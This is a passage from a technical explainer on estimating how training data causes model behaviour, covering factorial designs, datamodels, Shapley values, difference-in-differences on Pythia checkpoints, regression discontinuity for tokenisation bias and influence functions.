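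Bordt and Pawelczyk also checked eight findings from five earlier papers, and all eight held in the shared run. For example, leaked benchmark answers raised accuracy more when they were repeated more often, from about one point after four repetitions to 19 points after 144. Because the earlier papers had used different models, Bordt and Pawelczyk compared conclusions rather than exact numbers, so they would not have noticed if one experiment had slightly increased or reduced another's effect.

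When the outcome concerns a particular text, researchers can randomise within a single training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk randomly split a set of conversations, added some to the training data and held out 4,000 others to measure how much the model revealed about what it had seen. Each conversation has its own outcome, but a refusal rate describes the whole model, so assigning many texts within one run does not replicate it. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise against sharing a run between experiments that target similar behaviours or change a large part of the data.

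### Factorial designs

Suppose any of ten factors, such as data sources that a developer can include or leave out, might affect the refusal rate. One run with all ten would give only their combined effect. Testing every combination would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs, far more than most developers could do, but estimating each factor's average effect doesn't require them all.

The developer can instead train 64 models and include each source in a randomly chosen half of them, with a separate random choice for each source. To estimate the effect of the first source, they compare the average refusal rate of the 32 models that had it with that of the 32 that didn't. If outcomes vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error of the difference is

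√(4²/32 + 4²/32) = 1 point

Splitting the same 64 models in half a different way then tests the second source, and so on for all ten. Testing the sources one at a time to the same precision would take 32 runs for each source and 32 for a shared baseline, or 352 in all.

The 4-point variation has to include the effects of the other nine sources as well as seed noise. A source with an effect of 4 points that is present in half the runs adds 4 to the variance, so nine such sources would raise a standard deviation of 4 points to 7.2. Fitting all the effects together in a regression removes most of this extra variation:

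y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₀x₁₀

Here y is the refusal rate of a run, and x_j is +1 if the run included source j and −1 if it didn't, so the effect of source j is 2β_j. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use this coding for individual training examples in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*. They point out that assigning examples to runs independently at random leaves the columns of the regression uncorrelated, so the same set of runs can be used to estimate the effect of every example.

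Each of these estimates is a main effect, the effect of one source averaged over the presence and absence of the others. A source can have a main effect of zero and still change the model's behaviour, for example if it raises refusals by 10 points when a second source is present and lowers them by 10 when the second source is absent. The difference between those two effects, here 20 points, is an interaction. The 64 runs can estimate interactions too, but each estimate compares four groups of 16 runs and has a standard error of 2 points, and ten sources form 45 pairs. Testing so many effects also makes false positives likely, as does trying many combinations of prompts and judge.

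### Random subsets and datamodels

The same idea extends from ten sources to thousands of individual examples. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained hundreds of thousands of image classifiers on random subsets of a dataset and used the results to predict what a classifier would do after training on any other subset. They call this predictor a datamodel.

1. Choose a target, such as one test image, and a number to measure on it. Ilyas and colleagues used the margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one.
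2. Draw many random subsets of the training set, each containing a fixed fraction α of the examples.
3. Train a new model on each subset and measure the target.
4. Set aside some of the subsets for choosing settings and for testing.
5. Fit a linear regression that predicts the measurement from a list of zeros and ones showing which examples were in the subset.
6. Compare its predictions with the results for the subsets held back for testing.

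For a training set of d examples and m subsets S₁, …, S_m, the fifth step finds the weights w that minimise

(1/m) Σ_i (w₀ + Σ_j w_j 1[j ∈ S_i] − y_i)² + λ Σ_j |w_j|

where y_i is the measurement after training on S_i, and 1[j ∈ S_i] is 1 if example j was in the subset and 0 otherwise. The last term makes this a lasso regression, which favours solutions with many weights equal to zero.

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models on CIFAR-10, each on half of its 50,000 training images. Training each model took about 17 seconds on one processor. They used the same models for all 10,000 test images, so the only extra computation needed to fit a separate datamodel for each test image was the regressions.

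The datamodels' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the true margins on new random subsets when Ilyas and colleagues averaged 100 models per subset to remove seed noise. In a harder test, they removed chosen images from the full training set, which produces data quite unlike a random half. Predicted and actual changes in the margin still had a correlation of 0.96. The datamodels also helped to find classifications that depend on very few training images. For about half of the 300 test images examined, removing at most 250 chosen training images made the model misclassify the test image.

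The fraction α of the training data included in each subset affects which influences the experiment can detect. If a photograph of a plane resembles hundreds of training images, a random three quarters of the data will nearly always contain enough of them to produce the same prediction, so no single image will appear to matter. Smaller subsets sometimes leave out most of the group, which reveals its effect. But if a prediction depends on two or three unusual images, a small subset will usually lack them all, and larger subsets are better for identifying them. Ilyas and colleagues therefore fitted datamodels for several fractions, from 10% to 75%.

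### More factors than runs

With 10,000 documents and 300 runs, ordinary regression can't give a useful answer, because infinitely many sets of weights fit the runs perfectly. The lasso can still succeed if only a few documents matter. When the columns are nearly uncorrelated, as they are under random assignment, the lasso is roughly equivalent to estimating each effect separately, then moving each estimate towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. The penalty λ determines that amount, and the developer chooses λ by checking predictions on runs left out of the fit.

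A rough calculation shows why the number of runs can be so small. Suppose each document is in the training data for half of n runs, and outcomes have a standard deviation of σ between runs. The estimated effect of a document with no real effect has a standard error of 2σ/√n. The largest of N such estimates will be about √(2 ln N) times the standard error, so a real effect must be larger than this to stand out. With σ = 4 points and 10,000 documents, an effect of 2 points stands out after about 295 runs. With a million documents it takes about 440, because the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of N. When several documents have effects, each adds variation that can obscure the others. Lin and colleagues prove that if k of N examples matter, the number of runs needs to grow only in proportion to k log N.

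The lasso relies heavily on the assumption that few examples matter, which amounts to a prior about the causes. The assumption fails when many examples each have a small effect. Suppose 10,000 documents each raise the refusal rate by a thousandth of a point. Together they raise it by 10 points, but even with 1,000 runs the standard error for one document is 0.25 points, 250 times its effect. The lasso would set nearly all the weights to zero, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the data had no influence on refusals. Grouping the documents by source or topic and randomising whole groups would make the effect easy to see. Lin and colleagues extend their method to nested groups, such as users and the examples each contributed.

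The lasso can also fail when factors are correlated. If two websites appear in nearly the same runs, it may give all the weight to one of them, and which one can depend on noise. Assigning websites to runs independently prevents this, but lists of past training runs often contain such pairs. The nonzero weights are also too small on average, because the penalty shrinks them. A developer who needs the size of an effect should estimate it again from new runs, without the penalty.

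Leaving out the penalty from the start is worse. Without it, Ilyas and colleagues' datamodels fitted the subsets used to estimate them but predicted poorly on new ones. Even with 300,000 trained models, the errors on new subsets were larger than with 10,000 models and a well-chosen penalty.

### The linear datamodeling score

Random subsets also provide a test for attribution methods that need much less training. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed the linear datamodeling score for this purpose. Suppose a method gives each training example i a score τ_i for its effect on a target. The tester draws m random subsets of equal size, trains a model on each and records the outcomes. The method's prediction for a subset S_j is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score is then

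ρ( {outcome after training on S_j}, {Σ_{i ∈ S_j} τ_i} ), for j = 1, …, m

where ρ is the Spearman rank correlation, which compares only the order of the two lists. A score of 1 means that the method ranks the subsets perfectly, and 0 means that its ranking is no better than chance. Testers usually average the score over many targets. Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 trained models are enough to estimate it, while fitting an accurate datamodel may take tens or hundreds of thousands.

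Seed noise limits the score that any method can reach. Suppose the expected outcome varies between subsets with a standard deviation of 1 point, and changing the seed adds variation with a standard deviation of 3 points. Even a method that predicted every expected outcome exactly would have a correlation of only about 1/√(1 + 9) = 0.32 with the results of single runs. Training nine models on each subset and averaging their results would raise this limit to about 0.71. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) reports a best score of about 0.21 on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and attributes this to both the attribution method and training randomness. A low score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the highest score that seed noise allows.

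Even a method with a high score can overestimate every effect tenfold, because the score depends only on ranks. The score is also computed on random subsets of the training data, whereas developers usually want to know what would happen if they removed a particular document or source.

### When effects don't add up

The linear datamodeling score assumes that a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects. Park and colleagues note that nearly all attribution methods make this assumption, explicitly or implicitly. In the simplest case where it fails, either of two data sources, A and B, is enough to produce a behaviour. Let v be 1 if the model shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The table compares this case with one where the behaviour needs both sources.

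| | Either source suffices | Both sources are needed |
|---|---|---|
| v with neither source | 0 | 0 |
| v with A only | 1 | 0 |
| v with B only | 1 | 0 |
| v with both | 1 | 1 |
| Fall in v after removing A from the full data | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Interaction of A and B | −1 | +1 |

The first column is like the earlier case of two documents that state the same fact. Both leave-one-out effects are 0, although the two sources together fully cause the behaviour.

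The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the responsibility differently. Imagine adding the sources to an empty dataset one at a time, in every possible order, and crediting each source with the change that occurs when it arrives. In the order A, B, source A gets all the credit. In the order B, A, it gets none. Its average is one half, and so is that of B. For a set N of n factors, the Shapley value of factor i is

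φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other factors, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those factors come before i. The values add up to the difference between the result with all the factors and the result with none, so they are attractive for deciding how much to pay people who supply data.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires training a model on every subset of the factors, which means 2ⁿ models, or 1,024 for ten factors and more than 10¹⁵ for fifty. Lin and colleagues estimate the values with fewer runs by using random subsets. For each run, they draw a probability p and include each example with that probability. If p is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an example's average effect over such runs equals its Shapley value. In the two-source case, adding A matters only when B is absent,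 which has probability 1 − p, and the average of 1 − p over all values of p is one half. They show that the lasso can estimate these values from a number of runs proportional to k log N, if few examples matter and v meets a further condition on how it behaves as data is added.

Lin and colleagues observed this kind of redundancy in an experiment with poisoned images. Randomly removing up to half of the training data had no effect on how strongly the model favoured the attacker's wrong label. The poison's effect became visible only when the model was trained on between 10% and 50% of the data. Removing one poisoned image at a time from the full dataset would have shown almost no effect.

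The Shapley value also loses information. It is one half in both columns of the table, but a developer who wants to eliminate the behaviour must remove both sources in the first case and only one in the second. A factorial design can distinguish the two cases by estimating the interaction. A linear datamodel can't, because it has no interaction term. Fitted to all four combinations in the first column, it predicts 0.25 with neither source, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both. These predictions have a correlation of 0.82 with the true values, but they imply that removing A from the full data would halve the effect, when it would change nothing.

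Redundancy also spreads a cause across many sources. If any one of 1,000 near-copies of a document is enough to produce the behaviour, each has a Shapley value of 0.001, and the lasso would probably set all their coefficients to zero.

### From small models to large ones

Hundreds of training runs are practical only for small models, so developers often experiment on a small proxy and apply the result to a large model. Khaddaj and colleagues tested this approach by training models of different sizes on ten text datasets. The datasets that gave lower losses on each test were mostly the same for models with 57 million parameters as for models with 760 million, which took 175 times more compute to train. On two tests, the results matched closely even for proxies that did no better than random guessing, so a model can be useful for comparing datasets before it can do the task. The smallest proxies,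 with 40 million parameters, were much less reliable on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

Attribution scores for individual examples can also carry over from small networks to much larger ones. On ImageNet, Khaddaj and colleagues calculated scores from small networks and used them to predict the results of a network 1,000 times larger. The linear datamodeling score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19.

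The training settings can matter as much as the size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a web dataset with a version from which more duplicates had been removed, using a 125-million-parameter model. The original was better at one learning rate and worse at a slightly higher one. They explain the reversal with the change in validation loss after a single update:

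Δℓ ≈ −η g_val · g + (η²/2) gᵀHg

Here g is the gradient on the training data, g_val is the gradient on the validation data, η is the learning rate and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss. When η is very small, only the first term matters, and it measures how well the training data moves the model in a direction that lowers the validation loss. At ordinary learning rates, the second term, which depends on curvature, can reverse the ranking of two datasets.

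Wang and colleagues recommend training small proxy models with a tiny learning rate. They ranked 23 datasets using a 125-million-parameter model and compared the ranking with that of a billion-parameter model whose settings they had tuned separately for each dataset. The rank correlation was above 0.95 with the tiny learning rate and much lower with a standard one. However, they measured validation loss, and a proxy whose weights have barely changed may be a poor guide to behaviour that develops late in training, such as refusing medical questions.

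Tang and colleagues used experiments on a small model to make a prediction for a larger one. They fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters 512 times, each time on 100,000 examples with random shares of five kinds of data: coding, mathematics, knowledge, safety and instruction following. Because the shares must add up to one, any effect of adding mathematics is also an effect of having less of something else. For each run they also recorded three features of the pool they drew the examples from, such as its difficulty and writing quality, to estimate how the best mixture depends on these features.

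The analysis uses double machine learning. One model predicts the test score from the pool's features, and another predicts the mixture from the same features. A third relates the unexplained part of the score to the unexplained part of the mixture. In this experiment, the method reduces noise and lets the effects differ between pools. It can also remove confounding in observational data, but the mixtures here were random, so there was none to remove.

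The best result of a large search can be unreliable. Tang and colleagues retrained the same small model on the mixture that had scored highest in the 512 runs. It averaged 28.0, below the 29.9 of one version of their method and only slightly above the 27.0 of a mixture with equal shares. Luck probably contributed a good deal to the original top score, since it was the highest of 512 noisy scores.

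Tang and colleagues then chose a mixture for training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 examples. The model scored 62.3 on the development tasks, which had supplied the outcomes for the causal model, compared with 60.0 for equal shares. On tasks not used in the fitting, equal shares scored 49.6 and the chosen mixture 48.0, and none of the other methods tested beat equal shares. The effects therefore seem to have carried over to the larger model for the outcomes that the experiment measured, without improving performance more generally. They repeated the comparison at several dataset sizes to guard against chance, but this doesn't show how much these differences of one or two points would vary with the random seed.

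The size of an effect may change with model size even when its direction does not. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's shared run, adding mathematical reasoning problems had a clear benefit only for models with at least 546 million parameters, so an experiment on their 179-million-parameter model would have missed it. In their short interference tests, the same kind of data helped larger models less, because they could already solve most of the easiest problems. Accuracy on those problems rose by 45 points for the 1-billion-parameter model, 18 for the 7-billion one and 8 for the 13-billion one.

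## Inferring causes from the records of a training run

All the experiments so far involve training new models, which is often too expensive or otherwise impractical. Researchers may still have records of the original run, such as the order in which the model processed its data and the checkpoints saved during training. The developers of Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, released both. Anyone can look up which texts a Pythia model trained on between steps 40,000 and 41,000, and measure how well it predicted them before and after.

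The records of a training run are best suited to studying how training on a text changed the model's predictions of that same text. Each text has its own loss, so an analyst can compare texts the model trained on with texts it didn't. If the refusal rate of the whole model rises between two checkpoints, the analyst has no such comparison, and everything the model processed in between is a candidate cause.

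### Why seen and unseen text differ

Comparing a model's loss on text from its training data with its loss on other text can mislead, because the two groups usually differ in ways unrelated to training. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as seen text and articles from after 2023 as unseen text. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to any language model, picked out 94.7% of the seen articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones. Article date is a confounder here because wording changes over the years.

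Held-out text from the same collection is a better comparison, but it can differ too. The Pythia developers removed near-duplicates from one version of their training data and left the validation data as it was. Deleting validation texts that also occur in the training data doesn't fully fix this. If both copies of a rare document land in the training data, one survives, but if both land in the validation data, both survive. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which word counts alone still separated some groups prepared in this way, with an area under the curve of up to 0.86. (This is the probability that the classifier ranks a random seen text above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is chance.)

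Developers normally shuffle the data before training, which avoids this problem because chance decides which texts come before a given checkpoint and which come after. The model at that checkpoint has trained on the first group but not the second, and the groups don't otherwise differ systematically. When Wang and colleagues split the Pythia data at a checkpoint late in the first pass, classifiers that tried to tell the two groups apart from the text alone scored between 0.490 and 0.505. Published methods for recognising training text from the model's own predictions did hardly any better, at 0.487 to 0.513. Training on a text once usually has too small an effect to detect in that text alone, so the methods below average over many texts.

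The shuffle randomises when the model trains on each text. After one full pass the model has trained on everything, so the final checkpoint can reveal the effect of a text's position in the order but not of its presence. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) uses this to test whether a model came from a particular run. Models tend to give slightly higher probability to text from later in training, so the log-probability of a training text should rise a little with its recorded position. If the model is unrelated to that run, the positions are random numbers and the expected correlation between position and log-probability is zero. Reshuffling the positions many times, and counting how often the correlation is at least as large as the real one, gives an exact p-value.

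On Pythia, the test gave a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰ for the hypothesis that the 2.8-billion-parameter "deduplicated" model was unconnected to the data that still contained duplicates, so the model's documentation is apparently wrong about which data it was trained on. Lesci and colleagues had already left that model out of their study of memorisation because its checkpoints didn't seem to match the published data order. Researchers should probably run this test before drawing causal conclusions from a published data order.

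### Difference-in-differences

Two groups of texts will rarely be equally hard to predict. Difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics, deals with this by comparing changes instead of levels. The version that Lesci and colleagues use has four steps:

1. Choose a batch that the model trained on at step g, and a set of texts that it never trained on.
2. Measure the average log-probability of each group at the last checkpoint before step g.
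3. Measure both again at a later checkpoint c.
4. Subtract the change for the untrained texts from the change for the batch.

In symbols,

effect = [Ȳ_c(g) − Ȳ_{g−1}(g)] − [Ȳ_c(∞) − Ȳ_{g−1}(∞)]

where Ȳ_c(g) is the average log-probability at checkpoint c of the texts from step g, and ∞ stands for texts that never appear in training.

Suppose a model's loss on a batch is 3.00 at the last checkpoint before it trains on that batch and 2.70 at the next checkpoint. Over the same interval, its loss on comparable text it has not trained on falls from 3.02 to 2.80.

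| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained batch | 3.00 | 2.70 | −0.30 |
| Untrained text | 3.02 | 2.80 | −0.22 |
| Difference | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.08 |

Training on the batch lowered the model's loss on it by an estimated 0.08. By this estimate, the loss would have been 2.78 without that training. Comparing only the later losses would have given 0.10, because the batch was slightly easier from the start. Comparing the batch's later loss with its earlier loss would have given 0.30, most of which is the model's general improvement.

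The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without training on the batch, the model's loss on it would have changed by as much as its loss on the untrained text did. A constant gap between the two losses doesn't bias the estimate, but a gap that would have widened anyway does, for example if the batch contains more code than the untrained text and the model is improving quickly at code.

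The earlier checkpoints allow a partial check of this assumption, though nobody can observe what the batch's loss would have been after step g if the model had not trained on it. Before step g the model had trained on neither group, so the gap between their losses should be steady. If the gap was also 0.02 one checkpoint earlier, the assumption looks reasonable. If it was zero, the gap was already growing by 0.02 per checkpoint, and a quarter of the estimated effect may be drift. An analyst can also repeat the calculation pretending that training on the batch happened earlier than it did, which should give an effect near zero.

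Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, had a check of this kind when they repeated a stage of OLMo 2's training with extra documents inserted. They compared inserted documents with similar ones that they had held out. At the last checkpoint before insertion the average difference was within 0.0011 nats per token of zero, and afterwards it jumped to between 0.02 and 0.08. (A nat is the unit of loss and log-probability when the logarithm is natural, as it is throughout.)

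The other assumption is no anticipation, meaning that training on the batch had no effect before step g. An update can't change an earlier checkpoint. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained sets of small models that differed in a single row of one batch at step 200, and confirmed that their parameters were identical until then. With real records, the assumption can still fail if an earlier exposure is missing, perhaps because another copy of the text was in an earlier batch or the recorded order is wrong. The "before" measurement then already contains part of the effect, so the estimate will usually be too small. A warning sign is a sudden fall in the batch's loss, relative to the untrained text, at a checkpoint where the records give no reason for one. Lesci and colleagues reduced the risk by using the deduplicated data and concentrating on the first pass.

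Comparing changes also reduces noise, because a text that is hard to predict at one checkpoint is usually hard at the next. Let each group have n texts, let σ be the standard deviation of their losses, and let ρ be the correlation between a text's losses at the two checkpoints. Then

variance of the difference in later losses = 2σ²/n

variance of the difference-in-differences = 4σ²(1 − ρ)/n

The second is smaller whenever ρ is above 0.5. With 100 texts per group, σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.95, the standard errors are 0.071 and 0.022, so an effect of 0.08 would be clear with the second method but indistinguishable from noise with the first.

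Training on some texts also changes the model's predictions of similar texts that it never trained on. In the experiment of Banaei and colleagues, inserting other papers and documents improved predictions of held-out scientific papers by 0.0421 nats per token, and papers that were themselves inserted improved by only 0.0232 more. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change that the two groups share, so it measures what the model learned about the particular texts in the batch. That is the right quantity in a dispute about copying. But if the question is whether medical text made the model more cautious with new patients, the method removes the effect of interest, which is the shared change.

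### Memorisation profiles of the Pythia models

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia models of most sizes. Pythia's developers had saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so the researchers treated each stretch of 1,000 steps as one large batch. They sampled 100 sequences from each stretch and 2,000 from the validation data, and measured the log-probability of every sequence at 96 checkpoints. The result for each model is a grid of estimated effects, which they call a memorisation profile. It has one row for each stretch and one column for each checkpoint.

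Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer. In the 70-million-parameter model, memorisation was not detectable after the checkpoint at which it first appeared. In the larger models, average memorisation faded at first, then levelled off about 25,000 steps after the model had trained on the text. Speck and Shepard's experiment agrees with the result for small models. Fifty steps after a single exposure to a passage, their 124-million-parameter models predicted it better by about 0.04 nats, but the difference was no longer detectable by the end of training. For one of their two passages, though, the final test could have missed an effect as large as the original one.

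The immediate effect of a text rose and fell with the learning rate, as one would expect if larger updates leave a larger trace. But by the end of the first pass, the last stretches of data had the strongest remaining effect, and the effect of many earlier stretches was no longer detectable. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large updates early in training overwrite what came before, while the small updates at the end leave it mostly intact. This is still a hypothesis, because the last texts here were both the most recent and the ones with the lowest learning rate, and the records of a single schedule can't fully separate the two.

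An earlier study of the same models had found that order made no difference. Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's choice of metric and statistics. This is plausible, because the metric mattered a good deal in their own results. Most of the immediate memorisation they detected in the 410-million-parameter model using log-probability disappeared when they instead counted how many tokens it predicted correctly, since a token can become more likely without becoming the model's first choice.

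The profile of the 410-million-parameter model correlated well with that of the 12-billion-parameter model, so a developer could use a small model to predict which parts of a long run a large model will remember best. The small model's profile could not be used to predict how much the large model will remember, because a correlation ignores the size of the effects, and the larger models memorised more. The profiles of the two smallest models were poorer guides, possibly because those models are known to have trained unstably.

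All these estimates describe the particular models that the Pythia developers trained. Someone investigating one released model usually wants this, but another seed might have produced a different profile.

### Regression discontinuity

When a rule with a cutoff decides what goes into training, the cutoff can stand in for a random choice. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to study tokenizers. A common way to build a tokenizer is to start from single characters and repeatedly merge the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a size chosen in advance, such as 32,000. The string "hello" might get its own token, or the tokenizer might split it into "he" and "llo".

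The estimand is the effect of having its own token on the log-probability that the trained model gives to a string, averaged over the contexts in which the string occurs. Lesci and colleagues call this tokenisation bias. Comparing all the strings that have a token with all those that don't would be misleading, because the first group is far more frequent. But the merging procedure adds tokens one at a time, so every string has a rank. The last string to get a token and the first to miss out are almost equally frequent, and what separates them is a round number that somebody picked beforehand. Regression discontinuity compares outcomes on the two sides of this cutoff, K:

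ψ = (expected outcome as the rank approaches K from inside the vocabulary) − (expected outcome as it approaches K from outside)

Very few strings lie right at the cutoff, so in practice the analyst fits a line to a wider window:

Y = a + b × rank + ψ × W

Here Y is the string's average log-probability, and W is 1 if the string has its own token and 0 if it doesn't. The slope b accounts for the gradual change with rank, and ψ is the jump at the cutoff. The method assumes that, without the difference in tokens, the expected log-probability would be continuous at the cutoff. This assumption would be doubtful if the developer had moved the cutoff to include certain strings.

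In a model with 57 million parameters and a 32,000-token vocabulary, the estimated log-probability at the cutoff was −7.72 for strings with a token and −10.60 for strings without one. Having its own token therefore made a string about 17 times more probable, a difference of 2.88 nats. With 850 million parameters, the effect was around 1 nat, or 2.7 times. Lesci and colleagues used a window of 5,000 strings. The estimates were unstable in windows smaller than 500 strings and stable with at least 1,000 on each side.

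The result applies to strings near the cutoff. Every string as common as "the" has its own token, so the data contain no evidence about how the model would treat such a string without one. Lesci and colleagues think the estimate may extend further, because the fitted lines are nearly flat. But their comparison of vocabularies is a reason for caution, because the effect was weaker with a vocabulary of only 8,000 tokens, where the strings at the cutoff are more frequent.

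The records needed for such a study are often unavailable. Developers publish the tokens in a model's vocabulary but usually not the ones that would have been added next, so Lesci and colleagues had to train their own models. The same design could estimate how much a model learns from documents that barely pass a quality filter, if the developer kept the scores and text of the documents that narrowly failed.

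### Simple or repeated?

Suppose a model can recite a sentence that, according to the records, appears 300 times in the training data. The model may have memorised the sentence because it was repeated, or the sentence may be so simple that the model would have guessed it anyway. Repeated sentences on the web tend to be simple, as licence notices and stock phrases are. Shuffling the data randomises when the copies appear but not how many there are, which depends on the sentence. Comparing equally simple sentences would help, but the natural measure of simplicity is another language model's loss, and that model has probably trained on the same repeated sentences.

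Wei, Godbole and colleagues, in *HUBBLE*, built a set of models to answer questions like this. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. Each came in a standard version and a version with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted into the training data. They randomly chose whether each inserted text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed matching documents from the web data to keep the counts accurate. Because the number of copies was random, it did not depend on how simple a text was, so any systematic difference between texts with 0 copies and texts with 64 is due to the copies. The texts with 0 copies also show how well the model predicts such material without having trained on it.

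The loss of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens barely distinguished passages from little-known books that had appeared once from those that had never appeared (an area under the curve of 0.539). The area was 0.732 with 16 copies and 0.996 with 64. The same number of copies had a weaker effect in the longer run than in the shorter one. Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive text in more data, although the copies in the longer run were also further apart.

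Further models trained to study timing support the Pythia results. A model with insertions only in the first quarter of training had not memorised them by the end, while one with insertions only in the last quarter memorised more than a model with insertions throughout. Three other models, each trained with one kind of inserted text to check for interference between the kinds, behaved like the combined model.

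Banaei and colleagues combined records with random assignment in a way that required only one new training run. They matched documents into 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the last 50 billion tokens of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's pretraining. The control was a model the developers had already released, trained from the same starting point with the same seed and data order. For scientific papers, the effect on log-probability grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies inserted, from 0.0232 nats per token for one copy to 0.7258 for 32.

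Even with a control this close, the effect of one exposure was much easier to detect in a group of documents than in a single one. The effect averaged 0.0221 nats per token over 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, with a standard deviation between pairs of 0.0309. Thirteen pairs would be enough to detect this average effect with 80% power. When Banaei and colleagues used a single threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the held-out documents, they identified only 3.8% of the inserted ones.

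## Estimating the effect of data from gradients

Training records rarely show which texts changed a model's overall behaviour, such as how often it refuses medical questions. Influence functions use gradients from the finished model to estimate the effect of any training example on any behaviour measure that varies smoothly with the parameters. A count of refusals changes only in whole numbers, so an analyst would use the log-probability of a refusal instead.

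Influence functions estimate dY/dε, the effect on Y of giving one training example slightly more weight. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s to study how much one observation affects an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to modern machine-learning models.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose that the trained parameters θ* minimise the average loss over N examples. Give one example z an extra weight ε and minimise again:

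θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σ_i L(z_i, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

(1/N) Σ_i ∇L(z_i, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

This must hold for every small ε. Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Solving for dθ/dε gives the movement of the parameters, and the chain rule turns this into a change in behaviour:

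dY/dε = −∇Y(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Removing z means setting ε to −1/N, so the predicted effect of removal is

Y(D without z) − Y(D) ≈ (1/N) ∇Y(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇L(z, θ*) measures how much the loss on the example z would change if each parameter changed slightly. If the model already predicts the example almost perfectly, this gradient is close to zero.

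The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the parameters. Where the curvature is high, even a small step would sharply raise the loss on other examples, so the parameters barely move. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the same pull moves the parameters 100 times further in the flatter direction.

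The gradient of the behaviour measure, ∇Y(θ*), then converts the movement into a change in behaviour. An example can move the parameters a long way without affecting a behaviour that is insensitive to those parameters.

Koh and Liang tested whether the inverse Hessian matters with a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left it out, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared to help and every other image appeared to hurt, although many images with the same label were actually harmful. They also compared the full formula's predictions with the results of retraining, using a similar classifier for all ten digits and the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence. The predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely.

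They also adapted the formula to rewriting. Replacing z with z′ has a predicted effect of

(1/N) ∇Y(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇L(z, θ*) − ∇L(z′, θ*)]

so an analyst who plans to correct bad examples instead of deleting them can estimate that effect directly.

### An example by hand

Estimating a mean is simple enough that we can check every step. The data are 0, 1, 2 and 9, the only parameter is θ, and the loss on an example z is ½(θ − z)². The average loss is lowest at θ = 3, the mean. Let the behaviour measure Y be θ itself, so ∇Y = 1.

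The gradient of the loss on 9 is 3 − 9 = −6. Each example's loss has a second derivative of 1, so H = 1. The predicted effect of removing 9 is therefore

(1/4) × 1 × 1 × (−6) = −1.5

The mean of 0, 1 and 2 is 1, so the true effect is −2.

The prediction is too small because the formula keeps the curvature fixed. The 9 contributed a quarter of the curvature, so removing it reduces the curvature from 1 to 0.75. Dividing 1.5 by 0.75 gives the correct answer, 2. With N numbers instead of four, the prediction is (N − 1)/N of the true effect, so the error is negligible when removing one example from a million. But removing a quarter of a large dataset causes the same proportional error as removing the 9. In this problem, replacing an example causes no such error because the curvature doesn't change. If 1 replaces 9, the formula correctly predicts −2.

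Damping adds a positive constant λ to the curvature. With λ = 1, the total curvature is 2 and the prediction shrinks to −0.75. Damping has this effect because it is equivalent to adding a penalty, (λ/2)(θ − 3)², on moving away from the original estimate. Minimising the loss without the 9, but with this penalty, gives θ ≈ 2.14, a change of −0.86. The damped prediction therefore estimates the effect of removing the 9 fairly well if movement is also penalised, but poorly if it is not. Of the 1.25 gap between the damped prediction and the actual change of −2 without the penalty, about 1.14 comes from the penalty and 0.11 from holding the curvature fixed.

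### How neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, that the loss curves upwards in every direction, and that the change in the data's weight is small. Neural networks usually violate the first two assumptions, and removing a whole data source violates the third.

Developers normally stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Suppose someone had stopped estimating the mean at θ = 4. Continuing without the 9 would take θ to 1, a change of −3, but continuing with all four numbers would take it to 3. One point of the change is therefore due to the extra training rather than to removing the 9.

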